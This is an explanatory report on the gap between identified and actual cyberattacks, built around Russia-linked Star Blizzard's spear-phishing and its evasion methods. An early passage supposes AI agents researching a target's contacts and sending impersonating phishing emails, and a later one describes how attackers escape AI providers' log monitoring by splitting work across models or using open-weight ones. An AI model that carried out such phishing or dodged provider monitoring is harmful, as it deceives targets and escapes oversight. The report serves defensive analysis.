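# Undetected cyberattacks and AI agents: what state-sponsored phishing shows about the gap between identified and actual attacks

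## What it means for a cyberattack to be identified

A cyberattack is a malicious attempt to get into a computer, network or online account, usually to steal or damage information. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the term in much the same way and includes failed attempts. Public figures on cyberattacks come from victims, security companies, technology firms and governments. They include only attacks that somebody noticed and chose to disclose, so it is hard to establish from these figures alone how many others there are, or whether attackers' use of artificial intelligence is adding to them.

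The most common kind of attack is phishing, in which the attacker sends deceptive messages to get people to hand over passwords, money or access. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) found that 38% of businesses had noticed phishing in the previous twelve months, far more than had noticed any other kind of attack. Much of it is sent in bulk, and one large firm told the survey's interviewers that it blocks over 1,000 attempts a week.

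Spear phishing is targeted phishing. The attacker studies one person and writes a message that this person has reason to trust, usually to steal a password or a session token, which keeps a browser signed in and lets a thief into the account without the password. A travel company in the same survey nearly lost half a million pounds to callers who had spent twelve months researching one employee. States use spear phishing to spy. Star Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that Western governments link to Russia's security service, the FSB, relies on it and was still active in November 2026, two years after many of its web domains were seized.

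AI agents could do much of that research and writing. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent trying to get a reply from a particular official could look up the official's colleagues, draft a message in the name of one of them, send it, read the answer and decide what to try next.

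An attack counts as identified once a victim, security company, service provider or government recognises it as an attack. A target is anyone an attacker goes after, and a victim is a target whose account or system the attacker entered.

### From attack to public record

According to *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025), Sasha Romanosky wrote in 2016 that incidents enter a cyber incident database after being detected, reported and recorded. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel, with more stages, for harms from AI systems. For attacks by states, it helps to separate five stages: noticing the attack, reporting it, investigating it, attributing it and making it public.

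Attacks that do visible damage are easy to notice. Ransomware, for example, locks a company's files and leaves a demand for payment. A stolen password causes no visible damage, so the thief may read the mailbox for as long as the password works. *The Good, The Bad and The Missing* (2021), a review of research on small Australian businesses, warns that owners may not learn of a breach for months or even years, because quiet attacks show up only under active monitoring, which few small firms can afford. Security companies call the time between entry and discovery the dwell time. Organisations other than the target can also notice an attack. An email provider handles messages to many accounts, so it can recognise a campaign that looks to each recipient like one odd email. An AI company can sometimes find an attack in its own records before any victim does.

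Many victims who notice an attack tell nobody outside their organization. Among UK businesses that had identified a breach or attack, 40% reported their most disruptive one to someone external, including their own IT supplier. Of those that did not report it, 72% thought it too minor and 10% did not know whom to tell. A single failed spear-phishing email is minor to the firm that received it, but it may be evidence that somebody else's investigation needs. Victims of larger incidents have other reasons not to report them, chiefly the fear of alarming customers and investors.

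Outsiders can rarely check how many victims don't report an attack, but the FBI could do so for the ransomware gang Hive. FBI agents spent seven months inside Hive's systems and found that only about 20% of its victims had gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *We hacked the hackers* and Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023). Nearly all of Hive's victims must have known about the attack, so the figure almost entirely measures how often victims report attacks rather than how often they notice them.

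Legal duties to report incidents help less than one might expect. Britain's Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations require operators of essential services such as water, energy and health care to report incidents that seriously disrupt the service. In *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, Ali and Hicks (2026) used freedom-of-information requests to collect each regulator's total, which together came to 30 cybersecurity reports for 2024. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, counted 89 serious incidents in a twelve-month period covering most of that year. Some of the gap arises because the NCSC also deals with organisations that the regulations do not cover, but Ali and Hicks still think the regulations may fail to capture around two-thirds of serious incidents.

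Reported attacks are not always investigated, and investigators cannot always establish how the attackers got in. England's health department knew that five of its 2024 incidents were ransomware but held no information on how the attackers had got in. According to Ali and Hicks, even the security company Mandiant could not establish the point of entry in 34% of the cases it worked on in 2024.

Attribution is the judgement that a particular person, group or state carried out an attack. A single victim can rarely attribute an attack, because the evidence comes from similarities between attacks, such as the same server, the same forged login page, or targets that would interest one government in particular. Security companies, large email providers and intelligence agencies see enough attacks to compare them. An intelligence agency may also know who carried out an attack from a source it cannot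 reveal.

Publication is the last stage, and each holder of evidence decides for itself whether to publish. According to *Data Incoming* in War on the Rocks, security companies and insurers have plenty of incident data but treat it as proprietary. Regulators for water and transport refused to tell Ali and Hicks even the general types of attack reported to them; the water regulator cited national security. The American cybersecurity agency CISA published 17 advisories and reports in 2024, 14 of them about real attacks, while the NCSC alone handled 430 incidents in a year, out of 1,957 tip-offs. Ali and Hicks therefore treat the advisories as a curated selection. Much the same is true of any threat report, which is an account of attacks published by a company, research group or government.

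The stages don't always happen in this order. A government may attribute an attack before the victim has heard of it, and many published attacks have no named culprit. Attribution is necessary for counting Russian attacks, or Star Blizzard's, but not for counting all attacks.

### Four questions about one attack

Reports of cyberattacks often treat four questions as one: whether there was an attack, whether it succeeded, who did it, and whether the attacker used AI. Each needs different evidence, and answering one may help very little in answering the next.

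The first two can differ widely, as the UK survey shows. It found that 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack, but this includes businesses whose staff had only received a fraudulent email. A smaller share, 19%, had suffered a cyber crime, which includes phishing messages aimed at a specific organisation or person, whether or not anyone fell for them. Only 3% had suffered a cyber crime other than phishing. All three figures are correct, and any of them could appear in a headline as the proportion of British firms "hit by cyberattacks", but none is a count of victims in the strict sense.

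The hardest question to settle from the victim's side is whether the attacker used AI, because a well-written email looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. Investigators can look for traces in malicious code or for actions too fast for a person, but the clearest evidence, according to the essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, is in provider logs, the records an AI company keeps of what users ask its hosted models to do. The companies choose when to share findings from these logs. An attacker who divides the work between several companies' models leaves each company with only part of the record, and one who runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and use on their own machines, leaves no provider logs at all. Bengio and colleagues conclude that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow a confident judgement about AI's role in a trend.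 An attack enters a published count of AI-assisted attacks only if someone detects it and also recognises that AI was used, so a small count may mean only that few investigators could tell.

### The arithmetic of a published count

The stages combine by multiplication:

published count = actual attacks × chance of being noticed × chance of being reported × chance of being investigated × chance of being attributed × chance of being published

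Each chance applies only to attacks that got through the previous stage, so the chance of being reported is the share of *noticed* attacks that somebody reports. The formula therefore holds even if the stages are not independent. The first factor is the detection probability, the chance that anyone identifies an attack of a given kind.

The following table uses invented numbers. In the first year, attackers carry out 1,000 attacks. In the second, they carry out 2,000, and each is half as likely to be noticed.

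| Stage | Chance, year 1 | Attacks left, year 1 | Chance, year 2 | Attacks left, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried out | – | 1,000 | – | 2,000 |
| Noticed | 40% | 400 | 20% | 400 |
| Reported | 50% | 200 | 50% | 200 |
| Investigated | 30% | 60 | 30% | 60 |
| Attributed | 50% | 30 | 50% | 30 |
| Published | 50% | 15 | 50% | 15 |

None of the five chances in the first year is especially low, but their product is 1.5%, so the public hears of 15 of the 1,000 attacks. The public hears of 15 again in the second year, although unnoticed attacks have risen from 600 to 1,600. People working on the later stages in the table could not discover this rise from their caseload, because 400 attacks are noticed in both years.

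A flat count therefore shows that attacks are flat only if the product of the chances has stayed the same. Mengesha and colleagues rely partly on this condition when they prefer trends to raw totals, because a constant bias cancels out when one year is compared with the next. For cyberattacks, the bias has not always been constant. Recorded data breaches in the United States grew substantially after states began to require companies to notify the people affected, as one would expect if breaches became more likely to be reported, even with no change in the attacks. Large firms in the UK survey believed that phishing was increasing, but the survey's analysts could not tell whether attackers were sending more of it or monitoring software was catching more.

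Limited staff can also hold a count steady. The NCSC handled 430 incidents in one year and 429 in the next, while the number it considered nationally significant rose from 89 to 204. The total may depend as much on how many cases the centre can take on as on how many attacks there were. Incidents also take time to surface, so counts for recent years are too low. *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) aims to correct for this.

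The chance that an attack becomes public also depends on the kind of attack, so the mix of published attacks can differ from the actual mix. Suppose there are 500 ransomware attacks, each with a 3% chance of becoming public, and 500 quiet thefts of email, each with a 0.2% chance. About 15 ransomware attacks and one theft would become public, and a reader would think espionage rare. The mix also varies between real collections. All five cyber incidents that met the reporting threshold for English health care in 2024 were ransomware, whereas five of CISA's 14 advisories on real attacks concerned espionage. The health threshold depends on harm to patients and disruption of care, which a spy who copies files and leaves the system running will seldom cause.

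### When a lower bound fails

If every entry in a published list describes a different, real attack, the length of the list is a lower bound on the true number of attacks, but it sets no upper limit. Estimating the true number from the list requires knowing what share of attacks is published. For example, if 15 published attacks were 1.5% of 1,000, an analyst who assumed the share was 3% would estimate only 500. Statisticians can estimate the number of missing attacks by comparing overlapping lists, but these methods also rely on assumptions.

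Both conditions can fail. Some entries are false positives, such as an employee's login from a hotel abroad that a monitoring system flagged as an intrusion. Others are real incidents that were described incorrectly. Northern Ireland's government classed eight of its 33 reports for 2024 as cybersecurity incidents, then told Ali and Hicks that none of the reported incidents was a direct cyberattack on the organisation. Those eight make up more than a quarter of the 30 incidents in Ali and Hicks's national total.

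Double counting is common because several parties can report the same event. Scottish health boards filed seven cybersecurity reports in 2024, five of which concerned a single breach at a text-message supplier, SMS-Teknik, so the seven reports describe three events. One attack can also be counted twice, once as phishing and again as the ransomware that followed. To prevent this, the UK government survey puts ransomware first and phishing last, and respondents are told to leave out anything they have already mentioned.

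Failed attempts are real attacks and belong in a count of attacks, but that count is not the number of victims. A firm that blocks 1,000 phishing emails a week could truthfully report 52,000 attacks a year even if no intruder got in.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that news-based databases of AI incidents sometimes split one event into several entries, but argue that such a database is still a reasonable lower bound for most harms because so much goes unreported. This is probably true of broad totals of cyberattacks too, since few of Hive's victims came forward. The assumption is much less safe for a narrow category with a handful of entries, where the entries from one supplier's breach can more than double the count.

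## The 2024 seizure of Star Blizzard's domains

On 3 October 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it was seizing 41 internet domains that Star Blizzard had used for spear phishing. On the same day a federal court in Washington unsealed a lawsuit by Microsoft and the NGO Information Sharing and Analysis Center (NGO-ISAC), a nonprofit that had investigated the group. The court had authorised Microsoft to seize another 66 domains, bringing the total to 107.

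The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Disrupts Russian Intelligence Spear-Phishing Efforts* lists all 41 domains the government seized. Some, such as albuteroltab and gnibuprofen, look like the names of online pharmacies, while others, such as fasttruncatedoor, are unrelated words run together. The group put the domains in emails and documents to lead people to a server that stole their passwords, according to a Microsoft spokesperson in The Record's *DOJ, Microsoft seize dozens of domains ‘used by Russian intelligence agents’*.

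Prosecutors, Microsoft and two civil society organisations published accounts of Star Blizzard's attacks. Together, these accounts show how investigators found some of the attacks and why they could have missed others.

### From a friendly email to a stolen session

Star Blizzard's operators usually started with the target's acquaintances. Microsoft's *Disrupting SEABORGIUM’s ongoing phishing operations* (2022), which uses the company's earlier name for the group, describes how they looked for people at the edge of a target's social circle. They probably used social media and public directories, and they sometimes set up fake LinkedIn profiles. They then opened a free email account in the name of one of these people. Steven Pifer, a former US ambassador to Ukraine, heard from someone posing as another former ambassador he knew. Polina Machold, publisher of the Russian investigative outlet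 Proekt, also received a message from a supposed acquaintance.

Both cases come from *Rivers of Phish* (2024), an investigation by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. In the attacks it examined, the first email typically asked the target to review a grant proposal or a draft article, but the operators often attached no file. Citizen Lab believes they left it out on purpose. An email without a file or link gives a security filter little to scan, and a target who writes back to ask for the missing document has shown that they trust the sender.

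The next email carried a PDF with blurred text and a link that supposedly unlocked it. The link led to a copy of the login page for the target's own email service, sometimes with the target's address already filled in. If the target typed a password and a one-time code, the attackers immediately used both to log in to the real service and kept the session token. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as that code, therefore protected targets less than many users would expect. Citizen Lab found no spyware on targets' devices in this campaign, so antivirus software would have had nothing to detect there.

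The attackers could also stop a victim from noticing the theft afterwards. The clearest example is in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2023), which charges two Russians with working for the group. Prosecutors allege that on 30 May 2022 the operators posed as a State Department employee and emailed a nuclear engineer at a Department of Energy facility. Days later the engineer clicked a phishing link and entered a work password. The operators then changed the account's settings to send every email from the IT department straight to the deleted items, so the engineer was unlikely to see a warning about strange logins. In August they opened an account that imitated the engineer's private one and used it to write to someone else at the same facility.

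Other attacks took much less work. From December 2017 to August 2020, the group sent thousands of emails from a single account that posed as Microsoft's account service. A similar account posing as AOL sent about 170 in roughly three months. These messages warned of "unusual activity" and told people to change their passwords. Microsoft later saw the group send identical messages to several universities and think tanks to get their logins for a US grants website. One "attack" by Star Blizzard could be a long correspondence with one person or a single copy of a standard notice, so a count of attacks means little unless readers know which of these it includes.

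### How investigators found the attacks

The Finnish security company F-Secure began tracking the group in 2015 and published a report on it in 2017, under the name Callisto. Microsoft has tracked it since 2017. In 2022, Microsoft said it had been able to keep tracking the group largely because the group used Microsoft services, especially the file-storage service OneDrive, where it kept some of its PDFs. Microsoft could therefore investigate the accounts and close them. Microsoft also warns customers when it sees a state-backed group target them, and 30% of its warnings about Star Blizzard went to private email accounts.

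Microsoft can see much less of an attack that does not involve its services. Citizen Lab describes fake login pages for Gmail and Proton Mail, and the operators often wrote from Proton accounts. If an operator emails an activist's Gmail address from a Proton account and links to a server rented elsewhere, Google and Proton may be able to notice the attack, but Microsoft probably cannot.

Targets themselves told investigators about some of the attacks that Microsoft could not see. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, runs a security helpline for activists and journalists. It reports that in March 2023 the Russian human rights group First Department told the helpline about a phishing email that several international NGOs had received. In early 2024 Access Now and Citizen Lab noticed another set of attacks, on Russian and Belarusian organisations, independent media and international NGOs.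 Targets agreed to share the suspicious messages, and the investigators compared them.

The emails in both sets looked much alike to the people who received them, but the PDFs differed. Each PDF from the 2024 attacks had its language set to American English, gave a different invented English name as its author, such as Gracelyn Reilly or Talon Blackburn, and linked to a different domain. The PDFs from the earlier attacks had their language set to Russian, gave the author as "User" and sent several targets to the same domain. Citizen Lab concluded that two groups were at work, attributing the 2024 attacks to Star Blizzard and naming the other group COLDWASTREL.

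Other organizations supported Citizen Lab's attribution to Star Blizzard. The security company Proofpoint supplied PDFs that it had already linked to the group, and these matched Citizen Lab's in their format, their metadata and the way the attackers had registered their domains. Microsoft, Proofpoint and the consultancy PwC then each confirmed that the activity matched the group they were tracking, which is good evidence that they were all looking at the same attackers. A count based on targets' descriptions could be wrong, since many people would have blamed COLDWASTREL's emails on Star Blizzard.

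The investigators were less certain about how many attacks had succeeded. Some targets told Access Now they had ignored the emails, and others admitted entering their passwords. Neither organisation saw the passwords reach the attackers, so Access Now wrote only that the attackers had probably got into some accounts.

More people contacted the helpline after the report came out in August 2024. Access Now took their cases as a sign that the group had not slowed down, which is reasonable if the attacks were new. But some of these people may have read the report and recognised an email they had received months earlier. Access Now did not give separate numbers for new and old attacks. Any old attacks would have gone unidentified until the targets learned what to look for.

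Occasionally the group exposed its own thefts. In December 2018 it got into accounts at a British think tank, according to the indictment, and documents from those accounts later appeared in the press before the 2019 UK elections. In May 2022 Reuters and Google linked the group to a leak of emails, some dating back to 2018, supposedly from the Proton accounts of prominent Brexit supporters. A leak can alert a victim who has noticed nothing, but such leaks are rare. In 2022 Microsoft knew of only two leak operations in which the group had directly taken part.

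### The indictment and the link to the FSB

On 5 December 2023, ten months before the seizure, a grand jury in San Francisco indicted Ruslan Peretyatko, an officer in the FSB's Center 18, and Andrey Korinets, both alleged members of the group. It accused them of a hacking conspiracy that ran from October 2016 or earlier until at least October 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Russian Nationals Working with Russia’s Federal Security Service Charged* records that the US Treasury and the British government sanctioned both men, and that the State Department offered up to $10 million for information leading to them or their fellow conspirators.

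In the indictment, prosecutors allege that Korinets registered numerous malicious domains under false details, including one that imitated Microsoft's name with one letter changed. They also allege that Peretyatko and others used email accounts posing as Microsoft support staff to send links to Korinets's domains. Between April and October 2020, the group also moved large amounts of data to an internet address registered in Russia.

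These links tie the emails to the domains and the domains to people in Russia. They do not by themselves show that the FSB was behind the campaign, because a criminal gang could also register domains and send data to Russia. The choice of targets makes a gang less likely, since retired generals and diplomats are of more interest to an intelligence service than to thieves. The most direct link to the FSB is Peretyatko's job, but prosecutors did not explain in the indictment how they knew he worked there. They may have had intelligence they could not publish.

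Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand reached the same conclusion in a joint advisory that December. Industrial Cyber's *Russian FSB hacker Star Blizzard targeting organizations using spear-phishing campaigns* quotes their judgement that the group is "almost certainly subordinate" to Centre 18. The five governments share intelligence closely, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate investigations would be. Ukraine's security service linked Star Blizzard to another hacking group, Gamaredon, but Microsoft found no technical evidence of a link.

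The attribution to the FSB is well supported by the standards of such cases, because suspects have been named, several governments agree on it, and the pattern of targets is consistent with it. However, an indictment is only an allegation, and both men were probably still in Russia at the time of the seizure, where they could not be brought to trial.

The group's link to the FSB took years to become public. F-Secure did not publicly attribute the attacks in its 2017 report, and in 2022 security companies typically described the group as probably based in Russia. Governments named the FSB only in 2023. A 2018 count of attacks publicly attributed to the FSB would therefore have left out all of this group's work, even though F-Secure had already described it.

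### How the group hid

Star Blizzard kept its basic method for years but changed the details. Microsoft reported in October 2024 that the group used each new way of avoiding detection briefly, and altered or dropped it once it became public.

In 2022 many of Star Blizzard's domains imitated well-known services, with names like proton-docs and officeonline365. In August 2023 the security company Recorded Future published a way to spot the group's registrations, and the group then switched to more random combinations of words. This may be why few of the domains on the 2024 seizure list resemble an email provider's name.

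Microsoft reported in December 2023 that Star Blizzard bought its domains mainly from Namecheap, a registrar (a company that sells domain names). During 2024 the group spread its purchases over several registrars, including Hostinger, RealTime Register and GMO Internet. Microsoft had also described how the group sent links through email-marketing services, which kept its own domains out of the messages. Microsoft says the group stopped doing this in early 2024, but Citizen Lab found such a link in a PDF from March 2024.

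By August 2024 the operators were using longer chains of redirects. In one email that Microsoft examined, the link passed through two link-shortening services and a legitimate website before reaching one of the group's domains. A filter that checked only the first address would have found a reputable service. The group's server also checked each visitor's browser and could block the automated tools that security companies use to inspect suspicious pages. Citizen Lab noticed that the operators tended to wait about a month after registering a domain before using it, perhaps because some filters treat links to new domains as suspicious.

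These changes make it hard to compare one year's discoveries with the next year's. An analyst who searched for the group's domains among Namecheap registrations would have found fewer in 2024 even if the group had registered as many as before, and might have concluded that it was becoming less active.

The group's switch to Hostinger may have had causes other than publicity, since PwC had seen it use Hostinger as early as 2022. Citizen Lab thinks the group changes only as much as it needs to. Its operators still impersonated an acquaintance, sent a document and asked for a password, which helped investigators recognise them.

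### What the published numbers count

News reports took most of their numbers from *Protecting democratic institutions from cyber threats*, Microsoft's announcement of the lawsuit. None of those numbers is a count of all the group's attacks.

| Published number | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Over 30 | Civil society organisations that Microsoft saw the group target, January 2023 to August 2024 | Government staff, defence contractors and any organisation whose attack Microsoft did not see |
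| 82 | Microsoft customers whom the company identified as targets from January 2023 | People who used only other companies' services, and customers whose attack Microsoft missed |
| About one a week | The rate of attacks on those customers | Attacks on everyone else, and possibly repeat attacks on the same customer |
| 107 | Domains that Microsoft and the Justice Department seized | Domains that the group had already abandoned, or that nobody had found |

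The organisations in the top row are journalists' groups, think tanks and NGOs. The Justice Department's affidavit also covers other targets, including former intelligence officials, military contractors and staff at the Department of Energy. Microsoft had also reported "over 30 organizations" in August 2022, but that number covered less than eight months and was not limited to civil society, so the two figures are not evidence of a steady level of activity.

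Microsoft did not define "customer" in its announcement. A customer could be a person with a private Outlook account or a think tank with a hundred employees, and if the group wrote to five people at the think tank, Microsoft might have counted one target or five. More importantly, the count may omit people who have no Microsoft account. The governments' advisory noted that the group preferred to attack personal email addresses, which an employer's security staff usually cannot monitor. If such an address is with Gmail or Proton, both the employer and Microsoft may miss the attack, and the email provider or the target would have to notice it.

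The weekly rate appears to be the number of customers divided by the number of weeks. About 91 weeks passed between the start of 2023 and the announcement, and 82 customers over 91 weeks is 0.9 a week. If Microsoft calculated the rate this way, the rate adds no information to the 82 and assumes one attack per customer. Star Blizzard often targeted the same people more than once. The indictment describes emails to one retired Air Force general in May 2018 and August 2019, after which the group set up an account in the general's name to attack somebody else. A count of customers would include the general only once.

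The number of domains is the least reliable indicator of how many people were attacked. The group usually ran its servers in pairs, one to redirect the target and one to show the false login page, each with its own domain, so a single attack could use two domains. But the group could also use one domain for many attacks. In August 2019 it used the same domain against the general and, three days later, against an employee of a Defense Department institute. By 2024 it was putting a different domain in each of the PDFs that Citizen Lab examined, so it needed more domains to reach the same number of people.

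The ratio of victims to domains varies widely across Microsoft's takedowns. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* lists 330 domains for Tycoon 2FA, a criminal phishing service with an estimated 96,000 victims, or about 290 per domain. For RaccoonO365, a similar service, it lists 338 domains and at least 5,000 stolen passwords, or about 15 per domain. Star Blizzard had 107 domains and 82 known targets among Microsoft's customers, or fewer than one per domain. Part of this difference is real, because a spy who studies each target needs far fewer targets than a criminal who sells a phishing kit. Part of it may come from targets Microsoft could not see, but it is impossible to tell from the domain counts how large that part is.

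The 107 domains also don't cover the group's whole history. CyberScoop's *DOJ, Microsoft seize more than 100 domains used by the FSB* reports that the group created most of the seized domains in late 2023 or early 2024, some seven years after the conspiracy in the indictment began. Because the Justice Department and Microsoft coordinated their lists, their counts of 41 and 66 can't be used to estimate how many domains both missed.

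All four numbers are counts of targets or equipment rather than victims, though there certainly were victims. According to CyberScoop, prosecutors said in the affidavit that the hackers had obtained information on US defence and foreign policy and on nuclear energy technology. Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at Access Now, told The Record that some exiled Russian groups had to evacuate staff or cut off contacts in Russia after the phishing campaign. But ABC News' *The US and Microsoft disrupt a Russian hacking group targeting American officials* noted at the time that the authorities gave no details of how often the group had succeeded. A count of people who had entered a password on one of the seized domains would have been far more informative than the number of domains.

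In its list of past takedowns, Microsoft has since said that the Star Blizzard case "shielded thousands of targets", far more than the 82 customers it announced in 2024. The figures could be consistent if the thousands include everyone the group might have attacked next, or every employee of the targeted organisations. Microsoft does not explain the larger figure, so it is not a sound basis for revising the count of known attacks.

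### Proof of detection, or a sample

The seizure can look like a success for detection, since eight security companies and research teams had tracked the group, each under its own name, and prosecutors had identified two alleged members. Citizen Lab argues that the group's methods make some discovery inevitable. Anyone who receives an odd request from a colleague can phone the colleague to check, and a document that won't open is likely to puzzle people and lead some to report it. The operators can tolerate some discovery because the Russian government presumably protects them.

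Citizen Lab suspected that the total number of targets was "likely much larger" than the civil society cases it had analysed. It suggests that security companies are more likely to miss activists and small newsrooms because they learn most from paying clients, and these groups usually cannot pay. In 2017 it studied another phishing operation that served Russian interests, with 200 targets in 39 countries. Academics, journalists, activists and NGO staff made up 21% of the targets, the second-largest group after government officials. If Star Blizzard's targets were at all similar, an investigator who saw only governments and large companies would have missed a substantial share of them.

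Sean McNee of the security company DomainTools similarly called the seizure a "huge step" that was probably only "scratching the surface" in Dark Reading's *Microsoft, DOJ Dismantle Russian Hacker Group Star Blizzard*. DomainTools has a commercial interest in the search for malicious domains, and McNee did not estimate how many remained.

Both views can be right, because it is much easier to discover a group than to discover all of its attacks. Suppose each attack has a 2% chance of being identified, independently of the others. After 200 attacks, the probability that investigators have identified at least one, and therefore know of the group, is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. On average, though, they will have identified only four of the 200 attacks.

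Real investigations do better than this because one discovery often leads to others. An email provider that learns of a malicious domain can search its records for everyone who received a link to it. Star Blizzard used separate domains, which made such searches less productive, but similarities between its PDFs still allowed Citizen Lab and Proofpoint to connect attacks that shared no domain. How much these methods raised the share of identified attacks is unknown. Although the long public record on Star Blizzard is strong evidence that defenders could find the group, it gives little indication of what fraction of its targets they found.

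Microsoft said the lawsuit would help it learn more about the scope of Star Blizzard's activities and find and assist victims. Steven Masada of the company's Digital Crimes Unit wrote that "rebuilding infrastructure takes time, absorbs resources, and costs money," but he expected the group to keep setting up new domains. The court case would let Microsoft seize those more quickly, without starting a new lawsuit each time.

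Researchers at Citizen Lab also expected the group to resume its attacks. In *Disrupting COLDRIVER* (2024), Rebekah Brown said the seizure would force the operators to stop and rebuild, and spoke of what to do "when, not if" they resumed. Microsoft saw them change tactics about six weeks later.

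## What Star Blizzard did after the seizure

In mid-November 2024, six weeks after the seizure, Star Blizzard began emailing its usual targets while posing as a US government official. The emails invited them to join a WhatsApp group about support for Ukrainian NGOs and included a QR code that didn't work. Microsoft, which reported the campaign, thinks the operators broke the code deliberately so that interested people would write back, much as they had earlier left out attachments. Anyone who replied received a link to a page with a second QR code. WhatsApp uses such codes to link an account to another device, so targets who scanned it let the operators read their messages.

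The campaign appeared to be over by the end of November. Microsoft described it publicly on 16 January 2025, two months after first seeing the emails (Fenbert, 2025, *Russian hackers target WhatsApp in new tactic, Microsoft warns*). Someone who scanned the code in the last days of the campaign could have had an intruder in their account for about seven weeks before reading about the trick, though Microsoft's direct warnings to customers may have shortened that time for some. Microsoft did not say how many people had scanned the code, and it may not have known, since Meta owns WhatsApp.

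### Malware that changed when Google described it

Star Blizzard mostly steals passwords, but in a few cases it also installs malware to copy files from a target's computer. Shields (2025), of Google, described one such program, LOSTKEYS, on 7 May 2025 in *COLDRIVER Using New Malware To Steal Documents From Western Targets and NGOs*. COLDRIVER was Google's name for the group at the time. The target reached a web page with a fake CAPTCHA (a test to tell people from bots) and instructions to paste a command into Windows and run it. Security companies call this trick ClickFix.

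Google had seen LOSTKEYS in January, March and April 2025, so the group had used it for about four months before the public heard of it. Shields also found two samples from December 2023, disguised as part of the investigation software Maltego, but could not tell whether they came from Star Blizzard or from another developer whose program the group later reused. If they were Star Blizzard's, that period was about 17 months, and the group already had LOSTKEYS when it lost its domains.

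The group stopped using LOSTKEYS almost as soon as Google described it. Shields (2025), in *To Be (A Robot) or Not to Be*, reported on 20 October that new malware had appeared five days after the May report and that Google had not seen LOSTKEYS since. The first replacement installed a full copy of the programming language Python on the victim's computer, which was likely to attract attention. Google saw it only twice before the group replaced it with a better one.

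Anyone who kept searching for the old signs would have missed the new activity, as they would have when the group changed registrars. Companies therefore have some reason to keep quiet while they are still learning from an attack, which may explain part of the delay in their reports.

Meanwhile the group was still using its old method. In March 2025 a staff member at the press freedom organization Reporters Without Borders received an email in French from a Proton account in a trusted contact's name, according to The Record's *Phishing attempt against Reporters Without Borders attributed to Russia-linked group*. The email mentioned an attachment that was missing. Reporters Without Borders' *RSF targeted by a cyberattack* records that the attempt failed and took months to investigate, with help from the French security company Sekoia.

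The targets brought this activity to light. Infosecurity Magazine's *French NGO Reporters Without Borders Targeted by Star Blizzard* notes that two organisations reported attempts in May and June 2025, which prompted Sekoia to look more closely. Reporters Without Borders was one of them, so at least a month passed between the email and the report, even though the attempt had failed and the organisation had good reason to expect Russian spies to target it. A smaller NGO might have deleted the email without reporting it.

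### Larger campaigns in 2026

On 29 September 2026, Microsoft's *Star Blizzard refines phishing and malware delivery with the RedFlick technique* (2026) described three changes in the group's methods since January: large phishing campaigns, a new kind of sender account and a new way to install malware. Microsoft had counted at least 13 of the large campaigns, each with tens or hundreds of emails. Starks (2026), in *Russian hackers Star Blizzard expand targeting, change up tactics to reach Ukraine*, quotes the company's view that the group had probably adopted "a mass-mailing phishing platform" to automate them. Star Blizzard also continued to write to individual targets.

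In January and February, the group emailed users of the Ukrainian provider Ukr.net, threatening them with tax audits or fines. From March it wrote to NGOs, think tanks and governments in other countries, often inviting them to fake conferences. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian FSB-linked hackers scale up phishing attacks against Ukraine supporters*, adds that the group sometimes wrote to several people at one organisation and made the email look like an internal message. Microsoft suggests that the group may have been testing its new tools on Ukrainians first.

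These campaigns were large only by Star Blizzard's standards. Microsoft's range is consistent with a total of 390 emails, if each of the thirteen campaigns sent 30, or 3,900, if each sent 300. By comparison, Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) mentions an automated fraud campaign that reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours.

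Microsoft also said that the activity had affected more than 100 organisations, most of them in the United States and Britain. That figure may include organisations where nobody opened the email, so it is not a count of victims. Microsoft's earlier figure was over 30 civil society organisations between January 2023 and August 2024. That is about 1.5 organisations a month before the seizure, compared with 11 a month in 2026, but the rates are hard to compare because the later figure includes governments and financial institutions, which the earlier one left out.

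Other companies had published on some of the spring activity much sooner. On 26 March 2026 the group sent emails in the name of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, to deliver malware for iPhones. SecurityWeek reported that the investigation platform Malfors had issued a warning and that the security company Proofpoint had attributed the emails to Star Blizzard soon afterwards. According to The Hacker News (2026), Proofpoint had high confidence in this attribution. The warning and the attribution both came within days of the emails. It is unclear whether the emails belonged to one of Microsoft's 13 campaigns.

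### Why the new methods were harder to detect

The group used to write from free email accounts it had opened in other people's names. Antoniuk reports that since March 2026 it has also used accounts it created on websites it had broken into. Email filters are less likely to block a small company's real domain, which may have sent harmless email for years. The change also removes a clue for recipients who know to be wary of a think tank director writing from a free account.

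The change also affects who can notice the activity. When the operators opened many accounts with one provider, that provider could look for accounts that behaved alike. If they spread the accounts over many hacked websites, each website's owner sees only one account and may not monitor email. Proofpoint likewise traced the March emails to several compromised sender addresses, so two companies saw much the same change within weeks of its start.

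The new way to install malware, which Microsoft calls RedFlick, is harder for both software and people to detect. A target who answers the first email receives a password-protected archive, which email scanners usually cannot read without the password. Opening a file in the archive creates scheduled tasks, a standard Windows feature for running programs automatically. These tasks install a backdoor, a program that lets the attackers control the computer. Ordinary software uses scheduled tasks constantly, so their presence is not suspicious. The target only has to open the file, whereas ClickFix had required several odd steps, any of which might have made them stop.

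Bulk mailing, by contrast, makes detection more likely. An email sent to 300 people gives each of them a chance to recognise it as phishing, and investigators can compare the copies. Because the group reduced its exposure in other ways, its average detection probability could have risen or fallen in 2026.

### How one breach led to another

Google's *COLD RELIC* (2026), which uses the company's new name for the group, appeared on 17 November 2026. It describes linked break-ins at American organisations that Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, had worked on over the previous year. Google did not name the organisations.

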